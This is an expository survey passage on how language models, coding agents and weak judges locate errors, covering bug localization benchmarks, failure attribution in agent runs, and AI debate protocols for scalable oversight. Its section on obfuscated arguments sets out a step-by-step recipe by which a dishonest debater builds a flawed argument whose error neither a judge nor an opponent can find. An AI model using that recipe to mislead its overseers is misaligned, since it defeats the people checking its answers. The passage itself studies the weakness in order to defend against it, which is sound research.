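Language models can look for bugs in code that has no tests. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to locate bugs from training labels that record only whether a piece of code contains one. They added a small trainable layer to an existing language model and trained the layer to predict these labels. To make a prediction, the layer gives each token an attention weight. The researchers added up the weights in each line and took the line with the highest total as the bug's location.

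On Defects4J, this method picked a faulty line 33 percent of the time with an 11-billion-parameter model, compared with 27 percent when a 70-billion-parameter model was asked directly. On newer bugs from the same collection, the method's accuracy fell to 25 percent, while random guessing scored 17 percent. On code of 60 lines or more, every method that Stein and colleagues tested did little better than chance.

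Training on verdicts doesn't always produce a model that can locate errors. An earlier method that also learned from verdicts did worse than guessing with the same 11-billion-parameter model, because it nearly always chose the first line.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RepoDebug*, scored localization and repair separately. They planted errors in code files from public projects and asked models to detect whether each file contained an error and, if so, to identify its type, find the wrong lines and correct them. The last column below is the share of located errors that the model also repaired. This assumes that a repair counted only if the model named the right line.

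| Syntax errors | Named the type | Located | Repaired | Repaired, if located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.2% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 7% |

Claude was limited mainly by its ability to locate errors, since it could fix nearly every error it located. The smallest model in the table located more errors than GPT-4o but could repair hardly any of them, so a correct location may be of little use to a weak model.

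The localization scores may be too pessimistic, though. An ordinary compiler reports most syntax errors with a line number. A model that noticed a missing bracket could also lose credit by miscounting lines. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Whether localization still limits coding agents

A coding agent can search the project, run the program and revise its guess about where the bug is. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, October 2026) tested whether such agents still benefit from a list of suspicious locations. It used three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The bugs were the 854 currently in Defects4J and 500 from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems reported in Python projects. The lists came from six recent localization methods based on language models.

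In 17 of 18 comparisons, agents repaired slightly fewer bugs with the list than without it. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The agents had little need for the lists, since they opened a file that needed changing in 89 to 99 percent of cases even without one. With a list, they opened such a file up to two steps sooner on average.

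Even when the first suggestion was correct, repair rates changed by only −2.6 to +1.7 percentage points. But when one method's list contained no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on those bugs fell from 60 to 48 percent. Agents that initially followed a wrong list often recovered. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 67 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the method, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, in 35 to 67 percent.

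Shi and colleagues also found that bugs that are easy to locate tend to be easy to repair. On Defects4J, GPT-5.6 Luna without any list repaired 79 percent of the bugs for which one method's first suggestion was correct, and 63 percent of those that the method missed. This makes simple comparisons between well-located and badly located bugs misleading. For example, *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that an agent solved 75.9 percent of problems when it received very good diagnostic findings, compared with 61.6 percent of all problems when it received none. Some of that difference probably arises because problems on which good findings are easy to obtain are also easier to solve.

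Other evidence suggests that agents still fail to find the right place to edit. *AgentForge* (2026) examines 30 failed attempts by its own system and attributes 12 of them to a wrong file or line. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shi and colleagues' results, because an agent can open the right file and still edit the wrong part of it. The sample is small, and correcting the location might not have made those 12 attempts succeed.

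Agents seem to benefit much more from knowing why the program fails than from knowing only where. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a function that should return the middle of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One line returns *y* when it should return *x*. A passing test runs the same line, but with *x* equal to *y*, so the mistake has no effect. A ranking of suspect lines can point only to that line, while a diagnosis adds that the failing test reached it with *y* smaller than *x*.

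Their tool, FORECAST, produces such diagnoses without a language model. It runs the failing tests and related passing ones, recording which branches the program takes, how values compare and where data flows. Wherever the failing runs differ from the passing ones, it selects the condition that separates them most sharply. It then adds up to ten of these conditions to the bug report, in the order they occur. In November 2026, the researchers reported results for five agents on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The share of problems solved rose from 48.5 to 70.9 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2 to 56.1 percent with Qwen3.5.

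Most of the gain disappeared when Smytzek and colleagues reduced the diagnosis to the locations it mentioned or put the conditions in random order. A diagnosis of a different bug in the same project neither helped nor did measurable harm, so the agents were responding to the content and not just to a longer prompt. Shi and colleagues also found that describing the bug's cause could improve repair more than giving its true location did. These results agree with the earlier finding that programmers who had seen the faulty line often still didn't understand the fault.

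FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure, and in this experiment it used the developers' own tests, which some of the agents couldn't see. Access to the tests doesn't explain the improvement, because the agent that gained the most from the diagnosis could run all of them without it. The diagnosis lists conditions that distinguish failing runs from passing ones, but it doesn't prove that they cause the failure, because FORECAST doesn't check whether changing them would prevent it.

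*SWE-Doctor* (2026), which also diagnoses bugs by running tests that reproduce them, reports scoring 8.0 to 8.9 points higher than two simpler agents on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is between whole systems, so the diagnosis may account for only part of the gain.

An overseer with a failing test can run a tool like FORECAST even if she could not have found the bug herself. FORECAST takes a median of 40 minutes of computing time per bug. She then gives the agent more than the bug's location, which alone would have been of little use to it.

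### What makes a step decisive

In a mathematical solution, the goal is usually to find the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, because later steps build on it. A failed agent run may contain many mistakes, most of which don't affect the outcome. Suppose an agent has to find a museum's opening hours. At step 3, it opens the page of another museum with the same name, but it notices and goes back. At step 9, on the right page, it reads the winter hours instead of the summer ones and reports them. Step 9 caused the failure, even though step 3 was the first error.

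*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error in a failed run as decisive if the run would have succeeded had that error been replaced with a correct action and all earlier steps left unchanged. If several errors meet this test, the earliest counts as the decisive one.

Whether step 3 is decisive in the museum example depends on what the agent does after the correction. The formal definition adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes step 3 decisive, because the agent succeeds if it opens the right page there and does everything correctly from then on. The earliest mistake in a run would nearly always qualify, so the definition would amount to finding the first error. If the agent instead continues as it normally would, correcting step 3 probably doesn't help, because the agent still misreads the hours.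 But agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a researcher would have to repeat the continuation many times to find out whether the correction helps.

*AgentRx* (2026) looks for the step that leads to an unrecoverable failure, which excludes step 3 because the agent recovered from it. But whether a failure is recoverable depends on the agent. A more careful agent might have checked the hours again before answering, and then step 9 wouldn't have been decisive either.

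In practice, people identify the decisive mistake by reading the run, which is slow. For the Who&When dataset, three experts spent 84 hours in total on 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They had to check, for instance, whether a web page lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and they settled these by discussion. Labelling 170 runs for *AgentRx* took 62.5 hours.

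### Naming the agent and naming the step

The runs in Who&When come from teams of AI agents that take turns, so an overseer can ask which agent made the decisive error and at which step. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o both questions using three methods: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly splitting the log and choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. The percentages below are averages over two kinds of agent team, and over tests in which GPT-4o did and did not have the correct answer to the task.

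| | Random guess | Whole log | Step by step | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 20.6% | 53.5% | 32.1% | 40.5% |
| Right step | 11.6% | 8.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |

The best scores were 53.5 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where it went wrong. Having more steps than agents to choose from explains only part of this gap. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.41 and 0.03, so GPT-4o was moderately better than chance at identifying the agent but barely better at identifying the step. Providing the correct answer helped somewhat. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were no better overall, although o1 found the right step more often.

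Longer logs made the task harder, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. Finding the rough location was easier. In runs by the more elaborate of the two kinds of team, GPT-4o came within five steps of the error 43 percent of the time when it read the whole log. Combining the methods also helped. GPT-4o found the right step in 12.3 percent of those runs when it first named the agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, compared with 7.9 percent when it checked every step.

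Someone improving a team of agents may not need to locate the error in any particular run. All three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

Newer methods do better on AgentErrorBench, a set of failed runs in simulated households, online shopping and research questions. The task is to find the earliest step with an error. GPT-4.1 found it in 28 percent of runs when asked directly and in 45 percent with AgentDebug, a method designed for this task. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported 54 percent with a 14-billion-parameter process reward model. When the checker also had to name the part of the agent that failed, the three scores fell to 10, 31 and 39 percent.

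GPRM judges each step using its own earlier verdicts and what happened afterwards. This suits an overseer tracing a known failure, because she has the complete run. Later steps can show that an apparent mistake was a useful detour. In a separate analysis, giving the model the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it mislocated the first error from 38 to 16 percent. The model had been trained only on mathematics, so the skill seems to carry over to agent runs.

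Much stronger models still struggle to find the exact source of a failure in long runs, as the software-engineering results in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* showed.

### Finding the misunderstanding in a conversation

A conversation can fail because the assistant misunderstood something many turns earlier. If a user asks for a flight after 6 p.m. and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", every flight it proposes will be wrong. The user's rejection shows that there is an error, but not which recorded requirement caused it. In October 2026, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* introduced Loci, a method for ranking the requirements by how likely each is to be responsible.

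Loci considers each option the user might have wanted and works out which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if that option were the right one. Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under 200 euros", and the user rejects the only flight that fits. Four flights remain:

- two direct evening flights under 200 euros
- one direct evening flight over 200 euros
- one morning flight under 200 euros, with a stop

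If each requirement is 90 percent reliable, a simple version of Loci calculates a flight's weight by multiplying 0.9 for every requirement it meets and 0.1 for every one it violates. The two cheap evening flights and the morning flight each violate one requirement, so each gets 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081. The expensive flight violates two and gets 0.009. The suspicion attached to a requirement is the share of the total weight that belongs to flights violating it. It is 68 percent for "before 6 p.m.", 32 percent for "direct" and 4 percent for the price. These add up to more than 100 percent because more than one requirement may be wrong.

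The researchers first tested Loci on a guessing game with yes-or-no questions and planted misunderstandings. At the highest error rate, where each answer had a 50 percent chance of being misread, Loci's top-ranked choice correctly identified a wrong requirement in 74.4 percent of failed games. The best rival, which counts how many options would become possible again if a single requirement were dropped, did so in 62.8 percent. These failed games contained 2.7 errors on average, and naming any of them counted as a success, which makes the task easier than finding one particular step. When errors were rare, the two methods did about equally well, so Loci's advantage is in handling several errors at once.

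Repair in this setting only requires deciding which requirements to drop. Loci deletes a requirement if it is strongly suspect, asks the user to confirm it if it is moderately suspect, and changes nothing if it is weakly suspect. In free conversations, where the misunderstandings were the model's own, this took 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns than the best rival in each of four subject areas. It averaged 8.1 turns, compared with 41.8 for restarting the conversation. Much of the saving came from better ranking of suspect requirements. When every method had to confirm each suspect requirement with the user, Loci still needed 35 to 50 percent fewer turns than the best rival.

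Confirming a suspect before deleting it doesn't always save turns. In conversations about bookings, deleting suspects without asking took fewer turns than Loci's mixed approach, probably because the assistant could easily ask for the lost information again.

Loci needs a complete list of the options the user might want, and it assumes that the user doesn't change their mind and answers every request for confirmation correctly. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A list of possible flights is easy to draw up, but an overseer checking a proof or a large program has no complete list of candidate answers.

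## Debate as a search for the flawed step

An overseer can also leave the search for an error to an AI system that is rewarded for finding one. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge (a person or another model) decides which one wins. Developers would use the judge's decisions to train both models.

In recursive debate, one debater, Alice, splits her answer into smaller claims that together imply it. Her opponent, Bob, picks the claim he believes to be false. Alice then splits that claim, and they continue until a claim is small enough for the judge to check directly. Bob's job is to locate the error, and the judge only has to detect it in one small claim.

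In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to defend it. Bob objects that a library the function uses doesn't behave as she says. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

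Suppose Alice's answer depends on 1,024 steps all being right, and one is wrong. If Bob knows which one, he can keep naming the half that contains it, and after ten choices the judge has only one step to check. If nobody knows, Bob can only guess. Ten steps picked at random include the wrong one about 1 percent of the time, and the judge would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding it. Sampled completions guided the binary search over solution steps, but here the judge depends on what Bob knows.

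### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method and worked out what it could achieve in theory. One of their examples is counting the primes up to some large number. On a small scale, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate might go like this:

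1. Alice says that four of them lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob picks the second range.
2. Alice says that one lies between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16. Bob picks the second range.
3. Alice says that one is 13 or 14 and one is 15 or 16. Bob picks the second pair.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob picks 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

The judge adds a few numbers and checks one of them. A range up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take only 100 rounds. But Bob has to know which half Alice is lying about, and counting the primes in a range that large takes an enormous amount of computation.

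Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof.

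The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Their practical case depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave experiments to determine where this is true. In their own small experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, competition between the debaters raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

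In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript and problem input that a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

They obtain one limit on this number from cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation made of *s* simple logic gates. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the three values Alice wrote for that gate and its inputs. The total is

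log₂ *s* + 3

For 1,024 gates this is 13 bits. Ten of them locate the error, and the judge needs only the other three for its own check.

The main theorem covers far more than single computations. The problems that an efficient debate can decide are exactly those for which the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. By the paper's estimate, the judge needs about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That is roughly the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, and some questions may need more. For a computation with a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 bits.

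These figures don't count the length of the transcript or the debaters' effort. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the paper lists limited debaters as an open problem. The assumption matters only when the computation is too long for anybody to write out. If Alice can write it all out, Bob can find the wrong gate by recomputing each one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

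*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. To make sure the judges were attentive but weaker than the debaters, the researchers accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or shifting the meaning of what they had said. The researchers changed the rules to prevent this. For example, they let a debater question one of the opponent's teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. This exposed statements whose meaning the opponent had since changed.

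Even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. They saw no way to find the flaw except by going through every claim.

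The recipe doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the flaw is:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of these two parts in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows how the flaw gets lost. To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* (if *A*, then *F*). If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. If *A* is true, it is the other way round. Exactly one of the two is false, and anyone who can't settle *A* can't say which. She then splits both claims in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*:

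- *B* ⇒ *A*
- (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Again, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checks one at random will almost always find it true.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob can run a fast test which proves that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her two claims is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could find the smaller factor after about a thousand choices of *X*. The difficulty of factoring such numbers keeps RSA encryption secure.

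Bob has detected the error but can't locate it. He can't convince the judge by asserting that there is an error, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. The judge can't easily tell who is right by checking steps, because almost all of them are right even when Alice is dishonest. An overseer who already has a trustworthy verdict may not need to know where the error is, but in a debate the two sides dispute the verdict, so Bob needs the location as proof.

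Barnes and Christiano don't think that the RSA example itself would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about the factors of a huge number, so finding no mistake in the proof means more. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. One honest argument contained about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

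Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it. The argument has to be either small or robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. If it takes 100 wrong steps out of 1,024 to make the conclusion false, ten random checks will find at least one of them 64 percent of the time, and thirty checks 96 percent of the time. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may be rightly confident of an answer because of long experience, but unable to give an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

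### Writing the whole argument out

Bob can always find the flaw if he has time to look at everything. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore stopped using recursion. Alice writes out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks it. They proved that the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

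In this model, both debaters predict how a person would judge each step, and only the final check takes a person's time. For example, a researcher might ask for a review of all studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Deciding which studies have clear flaws would take many human judgements. Alice predicts all of these judgements, Bob disputes one of her predictions, and the judge makes only the disputed judgement.

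This approach requires somebody to write the argument out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a later account of the work, explains why this may be impossible. A model may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem quickly, but an argument in steps that people can judge could be as long as the model's training data. Suppose the model needs 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could follow. The full argument would have a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000 if she writes out her own 1,000 and then expands the one Bob picks.

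But this brings back recursion and, with it, obfuscation. Alice can divide the numbers below RSA-2048 into intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor, and Bob won't know which interval to pick. The same account considers letting Bob set a trap. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claims to know that an interval contains no factor when Bob knows that it does, he has caught her claiming an ability she lacks. The trap works only for problems that Bob can create with known answers. Producing even one solved example is hard for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly.

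### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick a part he has misjudged and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and at the end the judge decides whether the last small claim is true. In every round, Alice also gains or loses points depending on whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one, and she gains only if she correctly named the direction of his error.

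Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. She splits the steps into four groups of 256. Bob says that exactly one group is faulty and that each has a 75 percent chance of being sound, which is consistent with his certainty that the answer is false. Alice picks a group and splits it into four again, and Bob gives each new part a 94 percent chance of being sound. After five rounds one step is left, and Bob is 99.9 percent sure that it is right.

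If Alice says that this estimate is too low, she gains about 0.001 points in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. On average she gains nothing, so Bob avoids losing by being honest about his uncertainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first, completeness, is that Alice can secure a positive average payoff against any opponent if she is honest, can answer every part correctly, and splits her claims in a stable way. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either return to the truth at some point or face the judge's verdict at the end. Alice can name the direction of the resulting error, and because the stakes grow each round, her gain exceeds her earlier losses.

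The second guarantee, soundness, is that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her from gaining by lying, on average over a set of questions but not necessarily on each one. Bob's effort grows with a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts per split. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

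Stability limits what Alice can prove. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If a conclusion needs all four of its parts to be true, *ρ* is 4. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds of them do, *ρ* is also 4, even if there are hundreds.

Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed an error at this point in the paper's first version, from 2025. That version defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that a part is true given the answers to the parts before it. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that a part is true overall. Bob can say, for example, that exactly one of four sound groups is faulty. Each of his marginal probabilities is then only 25 points off, although he is completely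 wrong about the conclusion. At least one of his conditional probabilities is off by 100 points, because he implies that the last group must be faulty if the first three are sound. In the corrected protocol, the marginal probability carries over when Alice picks a part.

The example also shows why long chains remain a problem. If all 1,024 steps are right, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, and an honest Alice gains 0.001 points per debate. A dishonest Alice gains the same in almost every debate. Telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one takes on the order of a thousand debates, about the same as the number of random checks needed to find one wrong step.

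### Penalizing arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either picks a part at random for the next round or shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a paper Bob picks from them at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 do, a single error is enough to make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument instead of checking every paper.

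To choose a part, Bob can give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to at least 1 in every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. He uses the weights with the smallest total, which is the same *ρ* as in prover-estimator debate. He then picks each part with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice is lying, the parts she is wrong about form one of those sets, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Over *d* rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

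With three rounds of 99 parts each, the full argument contains 970,299 small claims. If *ρ* is 4 in each round, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 190 debates have a 95 percent chance. Each debate requires one human judgement.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. They hold for every question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the parts, not whether any part is false.

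Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the debaters and the judge can learn whether a step is right only by consulting human judgement, or a prediction of it, one question at a time. Finding the flaw then takes on the order of *ρ*ᵈ questions, which is 1,024 for a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right. The limit doesn't apply if Bob has some other way of knowing where the flaw is. He had such knowledge in the example at the start, which is why ten halvings were enough.

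If random checks expose the lie, an opponent may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a weak checker. The protocols work if the answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. The number of judgements the checker needs is proportional to the inverse of that share, which is 100 for a share of 1 percent, however many judgements the full computation uses. The method requires everyone to fix the computation in advance, so it can't replace debate everywhere. The paper also cites a proof that no such method can work in general for arguments that depend on every judgement being right.

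### The examples that remain unsolved

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version of a debate protocol. In the discussion, Barnes praised the technical work but objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The original problem was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Even before the new protocol, a judge could avoid being deceived by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated.

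The paper's answer is that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, she loses, and the judge goes without that answer. But she still can't gain by arguing for a false one. In the terms used for other checkers, the protocol keeps its recall and gives up specificity. That can be a serious drawback when the system is usually right, as false alarms were in the pipeline formula. Training may reduce the problem, because a debater who loses with unstable arguments has a reason to look for stable ones.

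How much usefulness is lost depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. Scientific and legal questions may often meet this condition. A mathematical proof doesn't, since one false step can ruin it. The 2026 paper suggests using a proof-checking program to verify mathematical claims and leaving less exact claims to debate. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

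Barnes also wants a protocol that can establish whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians who understand primality tests can quickly judge a proposed lemma about them, so their failure to find an error in a proof that uses such lemmas is good evidence that it is sound, but their failure to find a factor in some interval is no evidence that the interval contains none. None of the protocols so far lets a judge determine which situation applies.

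These methods all allow a weak judge, but prover-estimator debate requires a strong opponent. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model. Against a stronger Alice, Bob should expect arguments he can't defend against. The judge's final check also has to be sound, and Irving agreed that systematic errors in human judgement could undermine the whole scheme.

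There is little evidence yet on whether models can learn to play these games. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, but Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments.

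## What weak judges gain from debate: the experiments

Nearly all experiments on debate measure detection, because they score how often the judge gives the right verdict. Few record whether anyone found the actual flaw, so researchers have to read the transcripts for evidence about localization.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the critic checked the solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a trial debate about a mathematics problem in which the whole solution depended on the claim that a certain sequence maximized a ratio. The critic accepted this claim without verifying it. The final answer happened to be right, so a score based on answers counts the critic's approval as a success.

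### Hidden and visible evidence

In 2024, the advantage of debate seemed to depend on the judge lacking information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Two models argued for different answers, and a judge chose between them. Debate gave better results than consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol.

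The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes similar experiments in which debaters could take certified quotes from stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. A judge can trust such a quote and read a sentence or two instead of thousands of words. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage too.

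Also in 2024, a study led by Zachary Kenton tested weak AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, including mathematics, code and logic. Debate beat consultancy by less than it had on tasks with hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, add that debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer the question directly. The judges' position in these tasks is closer to that of someone overseeing a program or a proof, who can usually see all of it but can't tell whether it is right.

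### Objections that a judge can check

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. A model wrote an answer, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Neither copy had to defend a position it had judged false, so the critic resembled CriticGPT more than a debater with an assigned side. In consultancy, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

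The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's F1 on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The researchers also had samples of the transcripts reviewed for signs that the judge had done its own checking. The last column covers only correct verdicts.

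| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
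| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash's result is encouraging for weak overseers, because the model could solve only 13 percent of the puzzles itself but still judged much better with a critic's help.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, tending instead to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

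The useful critics gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which a program fails or a place where a grid breaks the rule. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. The critic says the program fails on the list −3, −1. A judge who hadn't thought of negative numbers can still follow the program through two comparisons, see that it returns 0, and reject it. But the failing input doesn't show which line is wrong.

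Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, F1 on wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points and F1 on right answers by 4 to 7. Without the critic, however, the Opus judge rejected many right answers, and the critic's main effect was to make it accept more of them.

A single critique did about as well as a full debate. In these three pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In the two Qwen pairs, the researchers also added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. This made no clear difference in one pair and lowered the score in the other, so extra argument did not provide the benefit that criticism did.

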